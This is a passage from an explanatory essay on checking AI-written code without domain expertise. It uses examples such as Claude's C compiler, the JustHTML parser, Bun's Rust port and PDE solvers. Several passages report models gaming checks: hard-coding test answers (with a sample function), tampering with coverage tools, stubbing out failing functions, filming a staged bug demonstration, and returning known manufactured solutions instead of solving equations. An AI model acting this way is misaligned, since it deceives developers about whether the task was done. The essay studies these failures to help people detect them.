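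In one case, C-Vise had shortened a program so far that it contained undefined behaviour, meaning that the C standard doesn't specify what it should do. For example, C doesn't define what happens when an `int` exceeds its maximum value. If `x` is an `int` with the maximum value, 2,147,483,647, two correct compilers may disagree about whether `x + 1 > x` is true. Codex tried to repair Claude's compiler anyway and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

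A developer who had never heard of undefined behaviour might well have kept it. The 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds, so learning to recognise them all would take a long time. But the compilers GCC and Clang can add checks that report many of these kinds, though not all, when the program runs. To use the checks, the developer only needs to know that undefined behaviour exists and which option to turn on.

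The reference program can be wrong too. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, reported more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. When two compilers disagree, a third can help show which is wrong, since two independent compilers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If a new compiler disagrees with GCC, though, the new compiler is much more likely to be at fault.

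A generator can also stop finding faults because the remaining ones appear only in programs it rarely or never produces. The 200,000 clean runs are evidence that Claude's compiler rarely fails on programs like those Csmith and YARPGen generate. For the parts of C that neither tool generates, the developer would need other tests or a machine-checked proof, which a few compilers have.

Both tools also generate only valid programs. Derek Jones tried invalid ones too. He has written industrial compilers and a book analysing the C standard sentence by sentence, according to Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). In *An LLM generated C compiler* (2026), he found that Claude's compiler handles correct programs well but is very poor at detecting programs that break C's rules of meaning. A developer with far less expertise could have discovered this by giving faulty programs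 to both Claude's compiler and GCC, if they had thought to do it.

The compiler also produces slow code, and the tests didn't measure speed. Even with every optimisation turned on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all of them turned off. Regehr suggests that Claude would have done much better if the tests had counted the instructions each compiled program executes and compared the count with GCC's.

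### JustHTML

The compiler's tests came from people who know C, and the same approach works for web pages. In Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Emil Stenström describes using several models to write an HTML parser, which turns the text of a web page into a tree of headings, paragraphs and other elements. This is difficult because many pages contain mistakes, such as closing a tag that was never open, and the HTML5 standard specifies how to handle each of them. Stenström discovered during the project how little of this they knew, and says that even after finishing it they don't know HTML5 properly.

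The public suite html5lib-tests contains thousands of such cases with the correct trees. The first version of JustHTML passed fewer than 1% of them. The models revised the code until it passed all of them, and did the same after Stenström restarted the project to make it faster. None of the other parsers Stenström tried passed 90%, and html5lib, the reference implementation, passed 88%. The suite can also test parsers written in other programming languages. Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, used about 9,200 of its tests to check a JavaScript version that took four and a half hours to produce.

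Stenström then had the agent delete code that no test used, assuming that the suite covered everything important. This cut one part of the parser from 786 lines to 453. Afterwards they worried that they had removed too much and asked for a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of strange pages. The fuzzer broke the parser, but the agent fixed each fault, and eventually the parser processed 3 million generated pages without crashing.

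It isn't clear whether the deletions caused these faults, but passing the entire suite hadn't ruled them out. Checking for crashes is also a fairly weak test, since a parser can produce the wrong tree without crashing. Stenström could have used the same random pages to compare the parser's trees with those of html5ever, an established Rust parser that the agent had already consulted, without needing to know any more about HTML.

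The suite also doesn't cover what JustHTML does with a page after parsing it. One added function converts pages to Markdown, a simpler text format. OSV's *CVE-2026-8445*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, reports that this function failed to escape angle brackets. A programming tutorial, for example, can safely display the characters `<script>` as text. JustHTML parsed such text correctly, but its Markdown output could turn the text back into a real script tag, which a browser might run. OSV's *CVE-2026-5388* (2026) lists further flaws in how JustHTML cleans web addresses and writes HTML, though most of those involving custom cleaning rules don't affect the default settings. A developer who knows nothing about HTML can still compare a program's functions with what its test suite covers.

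### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, knew the field. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he translated 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, for about $165,000. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun itself, so the same tests work for both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed the whole suite on all six platforms. Other copies of Claude had also reviewed the changes, and Sumner had read much of the code next to the original.

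The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. The team has since fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does something different. Here is a simplified version of one:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);   // Rust
```

The Zig and Rust lines both add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig program always adds the file. In Rust, the release build omits `debug_assert!` and the call inside it, so it never adds the file, although the debug build worked correctly.

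Sumner's other examples need quite different inputs to expose them.

| What went wrong | Cause | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Live updating of some web projects broke | `debug_assert!` removed a necessary step | The users' version, running certain React projects while a file changes |
| Bun crashed when reading some text | The Zig code ignored a leftover byte, and the Rust code stopped with an error | Text that starts with a UTF-16 marker, followed by an odd number of bytes |
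| Large projects hit a limit | A temporary value of 64 had stayed in place of 2,048 | More than 270,272 long file names |
| A package name appeared as "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" | The Rust code looked for colour codes after inserting the name | The interactive update command, listing a package with a link |

Differential testing should find the crash quickly. If a generator writes the UTF-16 marker and then a random number of bytes, about half of its inputs will have an odd number of bytes, and the old and new versions will behave differently on those inputs. Differential testing would probably never find the limit on file names, because few generators create a project that large. Bun's team later ran random inputs through all of its parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

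Comparing the two versions also can't reveal faults they share. The old Zig code was off by one when it reached the end of a list, and Claude copied the mistake. The lower limit on file names then let real projects reach that point. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of the list without reporting an error, while the Rust version stopped.

A failing test doesn't always mean that the new code is wrong, either. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error, because the old version ran out of the memory reserved for such nesting. The Rust version uses less of that memory and could read the file. Sumner, writing on the forum Hacker News as Jarred, says that they raised the number to 200,000. The change was reasonable, but making it required understanding why the test expected an error. Someone who doesn't understand the test can't tell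 whether a model changed it for this reason or to hide a fault. According to Sumner, the port deleted no test files and removed no checks from existing tests. It added five skipped tests to keep track of known faults that the suite hadn't covered.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model with access to the tests can make them pass without solving the problem. Regehr has seen models write specific test cases into a program, leave out inconvenient benchmarks and tamper with the tool that measures how much of the code the tests use. Suppose the engineer in the billing example adds a test saying that 8 and 8 minutes make one unit. The model could satisfy it like this:

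```
def units(minutes):
    if minutes == [8, 8]:
        return 1
    return sum((m + 7) // 15 for m in minutes)
```

The test now passes, but the program still bills two units for a day with two 9-minute services, where Medicare allows one. The engineer can discover this without reading the program, either by holding back some tests from the model or by comparing the program with a reference program on randomly generated days, since the model can't hard-code answers for inputs that don't exist yet.

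A program can also pass a differential test by calling the reference program. Carlini's compiler, which Claude wrote, openly called GCC for the 16-bit code that starts the Linux kernel on x86 processors. That code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's own output took up more than 60. Comparing the compiler's output with GCC's for that code would only compare GCC with itself. Running the new program on a machine that doesn't have the reference program would reveal such calls.

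A model can miss the purpose of a test without tampering with it. When Sumner wanted every part of Bun to compile, Claude at one point replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, saw a less blatant example when he reviewed Claude's C Compiler. He wrote that several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Such a design may give the right answers today but still be hard to extend.

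A developer should be cautious about evidence that a model produces for its own claims. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named one and made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried both versions by hand, the bug didn't appear as claimed. Codex had filmed an artificial environment made to show the failure. Luu didn't need special knowledge to discover this, but he did need to be suspicious enough to try the real program.

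Regehr recommends combining checks that place opposing demands on the code. He had Codex write functions for a compiler's "known bits" analysis, which works out some of a number's binary digits before the program runs. For example, if the compiler knows that a number ends in the binary digits 10, it can conclude that adding 1 gives a number ending in 11. One check made sure that a function never claimed a digit that could be wrong, and another measured how many digits the function determined.

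Either check is easy to satisfy alone. A function can avoid being wrong by never determining any digits, or leave nothing undetermined by always claiming to know every digit. To do well on both, it has to actually work out the digits. With both checks available, Codex wrote better functions than any Regehr had seen in LLVM or in the group's earlier research, though they were rather long because nothing limited their length.

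### Comparing several generated programs

Where there is no reference program, a developer can ask a model for several programs and compare them with each other. If two of them give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measure. Let E be the probability that a randomly generated program gives a wrong output for a random input. Let I be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs for a random input. Then

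I ≤ 2E

because the programs can differ only if the first is wrong (probability E) or the second is (probability E). If the programs differ on 10% of inputs, for example, the average program must be wrong on at least 5%. The formula gives only a minimum for the error, so I = 0 doesn't mean that E = 0.

Valentin and colleagues tested this with 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, a model wrote ten programs, which then ran on 1,000 inputs. When at least one wrong output occurred on a task, the programs disagreed somewhere in 69% of cases on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. For the model GPT-4o, this detection rate depended on the number of programs as follows:

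| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Running 10,000 inputs instead of 100 helped much less, raising the rate on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. Making the model's choices more random helped considerably, probably because it then produced more varied solutions.

Agreement between the programs is limited evidence that they are correct. On MBPP, the programs gave wrong outputs 30% of the time on average, and 19% of the time on tasks where all ten agreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding rates were 11% and 5%. The models are more than a year old and the tasks are small, so the exact rates may not apply to current models or larger programs.

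The billing program shows why testing can miss some errors. Suppose a model has probability q of writing the faulty line, which rounds each treatment separately, and otherwise writes Medicare's rule. As before, the two versions give different results on 56 out of 225 days with two short treatments.

| Chance of writing the faulty line (q) | Wrong bills on such days | Days on which two programs differ | Chance that ten programs all use the same rule |
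|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 23.6% | 2.4% | 60% |
| 100% | 24.9% | 0% | 100% |

Comparing generated programs with each other works well when the model is unsure of the rule, but often fails when the model is nearly always wrong. Generating more programs doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong rule. With GPT-4o, fifty programs per MBPP task cost about 10 cents, compared with 2 cents for ten, but if the model always applies the wrong rule (q is 100%), all fifty programs still produce the same bill. An older billing program written by someone who had read Medicare's manual would produce a different bill on the first day with two 8-minute services.

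## Choosing test inputs and deciding how many are enough

A developer can check an output against an older program or ask a clerk whether it is right, but only for the inputs the developer tries. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so nobody tries them all. Mathematicians can sometimes settle a question about infinitely many cases with four examples, but testers usually can't unless they know something about the program that makes a few examples representative of the rest.

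### What a clean run of random tests shows

Suppose a program gives wrong answers for a fraction p of the inputs its users enter. If a tester picks inputs at random, in the same proportions as the users, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

After n passes, the tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean run becomes surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which means solving

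(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong results per million uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
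| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 15 |

Thirty passing tests can't rule out a failure rate of one in eleven at the 5% significance level, though they feel thorough to someone who typed them in by hand. Using a stricter 1% level, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) calculate in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that a tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests to show that a program fails less than once in a million runs.

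The formula uses no information about the program, so a tester can apply it to a payroll system or a compiler without knowing either field. But the tester has to know what users will enter, which Hamlet and Taylor call the operational distribution. Claude's compiler handled the 200,000 YARPGen programs overnight, which puts its failure rate below about 1 in 67,000, but only for programs like those YARPGen generates.

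In the billing example, suppose 2% of the clinic's patient-days have two treatments of 8 to 22 minutes each, and the others have a single treatment. The faulty line, which rounds each treatment separately, produces a wrong bill for about a quarter of the two-treatment days, or 0.5% of all days. Thirty random days from the clinic's records have a 14% chance of including a wrong bill, while 3,000 almost certainly include one. Randomly generated days can't reveal the error if the generator only produces single treatments.

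The bound also assumes that the tester would recognise a wrong output, which an engineer who relies on the midpoint rule would not.

### Partitions and boundary values

Instead of picking inputs at random, most testers group inputs that the program should treat alike and try one or two from each group, a method known as partition testing. For a single treatment, the engineer might group the inputs into 1 to 7 minutes, 8 to 22, and 23 to 37.

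Testers also often try the values at the edges of the classes, because programmers can easily write "more than" instead of "at least" or set a limit off by one. If the model had written `(m + 6) // 15` instead of `(m + 7) // 15`, the result would be wrong for only four of the lengths up to an hour: 8, 23, 38 and 53 minutes. A test with a random length exposes this fault one time in 15, but a test with 8 minutes always does.

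The method depends on how well the tester chooses the classes. Hamlet and Taylor discuss a program that sorts triangles into types. A tester enters three equal sides and the program correctly answers "equilateral". But it might give the same answer for some triangles with only two equal sides, and the tester doesn't know which ones to try. If the program handled either all the inputs in a class correctly or none of them, one test per class would show whether the program is correct. But the tester would already have to know where the faults are to draw such classes.

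Hamlet and Taylor also compared partition testing with random testing in simulations, building on work by Duran and Ntafos. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes of input. Partitioning had a clear advantage only when it led the tester to run more tests where failures were likely.

This lets us measure the value of a piece of domain knowledge. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the engineer needs about 600 random days for a 95% chance of seeing a wrong bill. If the clerk mentions that days with several short treatments are tricky, 11 such days are enough. Somebody has to work out the correct bill for each day, so the clerk's remark saves almost 590 calculations.

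The engineer might have thought of those days without the clerk's help. The billing function takes a list, and an experienced tester will try an empty list, a list with one item and a list with several, whatever the items are. The engineer would therefore test a day with two treatments, but would not learn the correct bill for it this way.

A developer probably needs to test both strange and ordinary inputs. Strange inputs are better at provoking failures, but passing them is poor evidence that the program works in everyday use. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that passing one test in each of 100 classes of input gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about one time in 25.

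### When a few examples are enough

Some programs have a structure that lets a few examples show whether they are correct on every input. A polynomial in x is a sum of powers of x with coefficients, such as x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1, and its degree is the highest power. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 different points are identical. This is because their difference also has degree at most d and is zero at all d + 1 points, and a polynomial of degree at most d can't have more than d zeros unless it is zero everywhere.

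Suppose a developer asks a model to expand (x + 1)³ and gets 2x³ + 5x + 1. At x = 0, 1 and 2, both expressions give 1, 8 and 27. At x = 3, (x + 1)³ gives 64 and the model's answer gives 70. Three inputs weren't enough to expose the mistake, but four different inputs will expose any wrong answer of degree 3 or less.

With several variables, a systematic check can take (d + 1)ⁿ points, where n is now the number of variables. For degree 3 and ten variables, that is more than a million. Random testing needs far fewer points, as Lipton (2009) explains in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*. If two different polynomials have degree at most d, and the tester picks each variable at random from a set of s numbers, the polynomials agree at that point with probability at most d/s. For degree 3 and whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, one random point misses the difference at most 0.3% of the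 time, and three points miss it less than 3 times in 100 million. DeMillo and Lipton published a slightly weaker version of this result in 1978 for use in testing programs.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a similar check for matrix multiplication in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B, where all three matrices have n rows and n columns.

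1. The tester picks a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1.
2. They multiply B by r, and then A by the result.
3. They multiply C by r and compare the two answers. If the answers differ, C is wrong.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed. With r = (0, 1), they give (22, 50) and (22, 51).

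Each round catches a wrong product with probability at least one half. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The tester's comparison adds up the entries in row i for which r has a 1. Changing digit j of r from 0 to 1 changes this sum by the nonzero entry, so the sum can't be zero both times. At least half of all possible columns r therefore reveal the error. After 20 rounds with new random digits, a wrong product goes undetected with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a billion.

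These guarantees are much stronger than the 3/n bound because they don't depend on what users enter, but they do depend on a known fact about the structure of the problem. A function containing the line `if x == 4711: return 0` can agree with a polynomial at a thousand points and still be wrong. So the developer has to know that the code computes a polynomial, perhaps by checking that it only adds, subtracts and multiplies, and find a limit on the degree. The billing function doesn't qualify because it rounds. Freivalds' check tests one product at a time, so the program has to run it on every product that matters.

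Such facts are a kind of theoretical knowledge, but developers can often use them without being able to derive them. For example, a developer who could not have invented Freivalds' check can use it after reading the three steps above.

### A variance formula that passes ordinary tests

The variance of a set of numbers measures how widely they spread around their mean. For a sample of n numbers, it is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by n − 1. For 4, 7, 13 and 16, the mean is 10, the squared distances are 36, 9, 9 and 36, and the variance is 90/3 = 30.

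Many textbooks give a shortcut that needs only one pass through the data: add up the squares of the numbers, subtract n times the squared mean, and divide by n − 1. Here that gives (490 − 400)/3, which is also 30. Adding the same amount to every number shouldn't change the variance, since the spread stays the same. But on a computer that uses double precision, the standard format for decimal numbers, the shortcut gives these results:

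| Added to each number | Correct variance | Result of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 million | 30 | 29.33 |
| 1 billion | 30 | −170.67 |

Double precision stores about 16 significant digits. Adding a billion to each value raises the sum of the squares to about 4 × 10¹⁸, where the numbers the format can represent are 512 apart. The correct difference is 90, but the subtraction can only give a multiple of 512. It gives −512, and dividing by 3 gives −170.67. Recent versions of Python, which add such numbers more carefully, return 0.

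Chan, Golub and LeVeque (1983), in *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance*, call a negative result "a blessing in disguise" because it at least alerts the programmer to the error. Probably nobody would notice that 29.33 was wrong. They also show that the possible relative error grows with the square of the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Anyone who knew this would test numbers that are large and close together.

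A developer without that knowledge probably wouldn't have thought of adding a billion, since most people test a variance function with a few small numbers whose variance they can work out by hand. The fault comes from the computer's rounding, and more tests of that kind don't expose it. Algebra doesn't either, because the definition and the shortcut are the same polynomial, so a check at random points using exact arithmetic would correctly confirm that they agree.

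Yet ordinary inputs can cause it. Many programs store times as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, which is now about 1.8 billion. A developer who uses this formula to measure the spread of a few login times could encounter the fault on the first day. Testing with real data would reveal it even to someone who has never heard of rounding errors, as long as they notice the absurd result.

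Programmers have made this mistake for decades. D'Aprano (2013), in *PEP 450*, the proposal that gave Python its own statistics module, complains that they keep reinventing the same inaccurate code. The shortcut also appears in published libraries. According to *Welford in Lisp*, the statistics module of the language newLISP gives the correct variance, 2.5, for the numbers 1 to 5, but gives −16384 after ten billion is added to each. A developer who used that module as the reference program might trust a wrong answer. If a language model learned the shortcut from the same sources, which is plausible, comparing several programs it generated wouldn't help much either. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use Python's `statistics.variance`.

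### Property-based testing

D’Aprano exposes the faulty formula with two properties: adding a constant must not change the variance, and the variance must never be negative. Neither requires knowing the correct variance of anything. In property-based testing, the developer writes such a property and a tool generates the inputs. The method goes back to QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell that Claessen and Hughes introduced in 2000. With Hypothesis, the usual library for Python, a test of the first property could look like this:

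```
@given(lists(integers(0, 100), min_size=2, max_size=20),
       integers(0, 10**12))
def test_shift(data, c):
    moved = [x + c for x in data]
    assert abs(variance(moved) - variance(data)) < 0.01
```

The lines starting with `@given` specify a list of 2 to 20 whole numbers between 0 and 100, and a constant `c` of up to a trillion. The test adds `c` to every number and checks that the variance stays almost the same. Hypothesis tries 100 such inputs by default, which should be plenty here. When an input fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also fails and shows it to the developer.

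The developer still chooses the ranges. If the limit for `c` were 100 instead of a trillion, the faulty formula would pass every time. The tool makes it easy to request huge, tiny, negative and empty inputs, so a developer who doesn't know which ones matter can allow them all.

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, show how much input ranges matter. HumanEval, the collection of short Python tasks, has an average of 7.7 tests per task. When they ran its 164 reference solutions against a version with about 80 times as many tests, 21 failed. They selected 16 of these whose faults involved unusual inputs or slow running, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both property tests and tests with fixed examples.

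Example tests and property tests each exposed 11 of the 16 faults, and together they exposed 13. One function was too slow for large inputs. The property test found this because it tried inputs up to 100, while the examples stopped at 35. Another function gave wrong answers for zero and negative numbers. The examples caught this because they included 0, −1 and −7, while every property test had limited the input to 1 or more.

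Before counting, Tanaka and colleagues also discarded 48 of the 468 example tests and 7 of the 146 property tests as defective, some because they expected the wrong output. A developer who doesn't know the right outputs would find it much harder to identify the defective tests. The sample is small and the model is old, but properties seem easier to get right, probably because the model doesn't have to calculate a specific answer.

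A developer can check some properties with hardly any knowledge of the field. For example, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once, and decoding an encoded message should return the original. These checks can miss a fault that depends on a specific rule, such as a Medicare rule. Properties that link several runs, called metamorphic relations, are especially useful when nobody knows the right answer.

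### Measuring the tests with deliberate faults

A developer can use mutation testing to measure how sensitive a set of tests is to faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Testers call these copies mutants and say that a test kills a mutant if the test fails on that copy. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests kill.

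The engineer could write three sets of tests for the faulty billing line, `sum((m + 7) // 15 for m in minutes)`. The first set expects one unit for 10 minutes and two for 30. The second uses the boundary values 7, 8, 22 and 23. The third adds a day with two 8-minute treatments, for which the engineer expects two units.

| Change to the line | 10 and 30 | 7, 8, 22 and 23 | Boundary values plus the 8-and-8 day |
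|---|---|---|---|
| 7 becomes 8 | survives | killed | killed |
| 7 becomes 6 | survives | killed | killed |
| 15 becomes 16 | survives | killed | killed |
| 15 becomes 14 | survives | killed | killed |
| `+` becomes `-` | killed | killed | killed |
| `sum` becomes `max` | survives | survives | killed |
| Mutation score | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The boundary values do far better than 10 and 30, and the engineer can see this without knowing anything about billing. The mutant with `max` is even more useful because it shows the engineer which kind of day is missing from the tests. It returns the units for the longest treatment instead of adding them all up, and it survives because no test has a day with more than one treatment.

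But the engineer also has to supply the expected result for that day. With the midpoint rule in mind, they write 2, and the tests reach a perfect mutation score on a program that overbills Medicare. If they ask the clerk and write 1, the test fails on the original program. Mutation testing measures whether the tests would fail if the code were changed, so it can't show that the original code was right.

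A mutation score is still more informative than code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of an absolute-value function whose only test checks that the absolute value of 0 is 0. A mutant that changes the condition `x >= 0` to `x == 0` gives negative results for positive numbers, but the test runs the changed line and still passes. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses mutants because higher coverage doesn't always mean finding more bugs.

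Some mutants survive because they aren't faulty. If a function returns `x` when `x >= 0` and `-x` otherwise, changing the condition to `x > 0` makes no difference, since minus zero is zero. No test can kill such a mutant, and someone has to read the code to recognise it. A mutation score below 100% therefore doesn't always mean that a test is missing.

Mutation testing also assumes that programmers write nearly correct programs and that tests that detect simple faults also detect complex ones (*Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, 2026). The first assumption is doubtful when neither the developer nor the model knows the field. A program built on the wrong rule may be far from correct, even if its code differs from the correct program's by only a few characters.

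Models can write tests that score well. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) found almost identical kill rates for a suite written by Claude and the suite of Django, a widely used web framework. But tests that a model derives from faulty code will pass when the code behaves wrongly. *PROGRESS* (2026) therefore derives properties from what the code is supposed to do. Of 880 properties generated this way, 816 passed on the original programs, and the other 64 counted as false alarms.

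Running the same property on more inputs soon finds few new faults. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) cites a study by Ravi and Coblenz of 40 Python projects, in which property tests killed 467 mutants, 96% of them within the first 350 inputs. Each property test was about 50 times as effective as an ordinary test. A developer who has run a few hundred inputs without a failure may therefore gain more from adding another property, or widening the range of inputs, than from another million runs.

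Property tests can miss a bug when none of them checks the property it violates. In Canedo's own air traffic control simulator, waiting aircraft are supposed to fly loops over a fixed point. One flew loops of the right shape 8.5 nautical miles from that point, and all the property tests passed because they checked the order of the turns but not the position.

When Canedo ran 366 mutants of the simulator, the property tests killed only three that the ordinary tests had missed. One mutant lowered an aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made its loop 24% too narrow. The test allowed a deviation of 6%, but it calculated the expected width using the simulator's own function and the same wrong speed, so the two numbers still matched. When Canedo took the expected values from the published flight procedures instead, without changing the simulator, the test killed 8 more of the 46 mutants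 in that part of the code.

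## Checking results when nobody knows the right answer

Canedo could take the correct shape of a waiting loop from published flight procedures. For much scientific code, such as a simulation of heat in a new engine part, no such source exists, and even a physicist can't say what the output should be. But a physicist knows conditions that any correct output must satisfy, and a developer can often use that knowledge.

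Most of the programs in this section solve partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how a quantity such as temperature varies in space and time. A computer can't calculate the temperature at every point, so it calculates it only at points on a grid, which makes the result slightly off even if the code is correct. The tester has to distinguish this harmless error from one caused by a bug.

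### Metamorphic relations

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed using metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a program's outputs should relate when its inputs change, when there is no oracle, or way to tell whether an output is correct. For example, adding a constant to every number should leave the variance unchanged.

For every x, sin(π − x) = sin x. Suppose a model writes a sine function that calculates x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only for small x. It returns 0.479 for x = 0.5 and 0.641 for π − 0.5. The two results should be equal, so the developer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the sine of either number.

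A function that returns 2 sin x, or one that always returns 0, would pass this test. Both fail a different relation, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. School textbooks contain both formulas, so sine is an easy case.

Chen and colleagues write that the method "generally requires the use of problem domain knowledge". One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route is the shortest, but a developer can check that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. This relation fails if the network has one-way streets. A developer who overlooks them will get false alarms and may ask the model to change a correct program.

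Closing a street can never make the shortest route shorter, with or without one-way streets. But this rule doesn't hold for travel times in a program that simulates congested traffic, because closing a road sometimes speeds up everyone's journey (Braess's paradox). The rule seems obvious, so a developer who hasn't studied traffic would have little reason to doubt it.

A model can suggest relations but may judge them poorly. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), GPT-4 proposed relations for programs including sine and shortest path. A GPT model gave them full marks for correctness, but human experts gave them lower marks. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones probably do better. In some fields, the theory already includes proven relations. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) makes this point about optimisation, where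 a program looks for the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints. For example, adding a constraint can never lower the cost of the cheapest plan. It seems sensible to ask the model for a proof or a textbook reference with each relation.

### Conserved quantities

In many physical systems, some total can't change. For example, if a metal rod is perfectly insulated, heat can move along it but can't enter or leave. Suppose a program divides such a rod into four equal pieces with temperatures of 100, 20, 0 and 0 degrees. In each step, a fifth of the temperature difference between two neighbouring pieces flows from the warmer to the cooler one. In the first step, 16 degrees move from the first piece to the second, and 4 degrees move from the second to the third.

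| Program | Temperatures after one step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84, 32, 4, 0 | 120 |
| Air at 0 degrees cools the ends of the rod | 64, 32, 4, 0 | 100 |
| Heat flows twice as fast as it should | 68, 44, 8, 0 | 120 |

All three results look plausible. The sum was 120 at the start and should stay the same, so the program that cools the ends must be wrong. Comparing sums doesn't reveal the program in which heat flows too fast, because the speed of the flow along the rod doesn't change the total.

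The developer has to know which quantity is conserved and whether anything can enter or leave. If the rod contains a heater, for example, the total must rise by exactly the heat supplied. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Hamdi and colleagues, 2025) lists several such checks that are standard in mechanics. One is equilibrium, which requires the forces from a bridge's supports to add up to the weight of the bridge and its load. A textbook or a model can supply the law, but the developer may have to ask the person who wants the simulation whether the real rod is insulated.

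### Problems built backwards from a chosen solution

A tester can obtain a problem with a known answer by choosing the answer first and then working out the problem it belongs to. Engineers call this the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose a rod of length 1 has both ends held at 0 degrees and a heat source f(x) that varies along its length. In suitable units, the final temperature u(x) satisfies

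−u″(x) = f(x)

where u″ is the second derivative of u.

1. The tester chooses a temperature that is 0 at both ends, such as u(x) = sin(πx).
2. Differentiating it twice and changing the sign gives π² sin(πx), so this is the heat source that would produce the chosen temperature.
3. The tester runs the program with this heat source and compares the output with sin(πx).

The test checks the program's mathematics, so no real heater needs to behave like this. The tester has to know which equation the program should solve and how to differentiate the chosen solution, though symbolic algebra software or a language model can do the differentiation. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes an agent that constructs such problems and runs the tests itself.

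A model that sees the problem can also work out the chosen solution from the problem data. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, attempt 290 such tasks five times each. Of the 1,450 programs, 1,162 passed, but 120 of those only evaluated the chosen solution, and another five ran a solver and then returned the chosen solution instead of the solver's result. In the rod example, the agent would see the source π² sin(πx) and write a program that returns sin(πx) without solving the equation.

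The 125 programs could be detected because their errors were below 10⁻¹⁴, essentially rounding error, while a program that works on a grid normally has much larger errors. When Linghu and Wang forbade the shortcut, every program that passed solved its equation, including 107 of the 125 runs that had previously avoided doing so. A developer can also rerun the unchanged program on a new problem. With the source 4π² sin(2πx), the rod program should return sin(2πx), and a program with the old answer built in will fail.

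A failed test may also mean that the tester made a mistake. Linghu and Wang found that 10 of their own tasks gave the source with the wrong sign. In another of their experiments, two programs failed a task because they solved the problem exactly as stated, which gave the negative of the expected answer.

### How fast the error falls

With a finer grid, a correct program should get closer to the exact solution, and numerical analysts can usually predict how fast. If the error is e₁ on one grid and e₂ on a grid with half the spacing, the observed order of accuracy is

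p = ln(e₁/e₂) / ln 2

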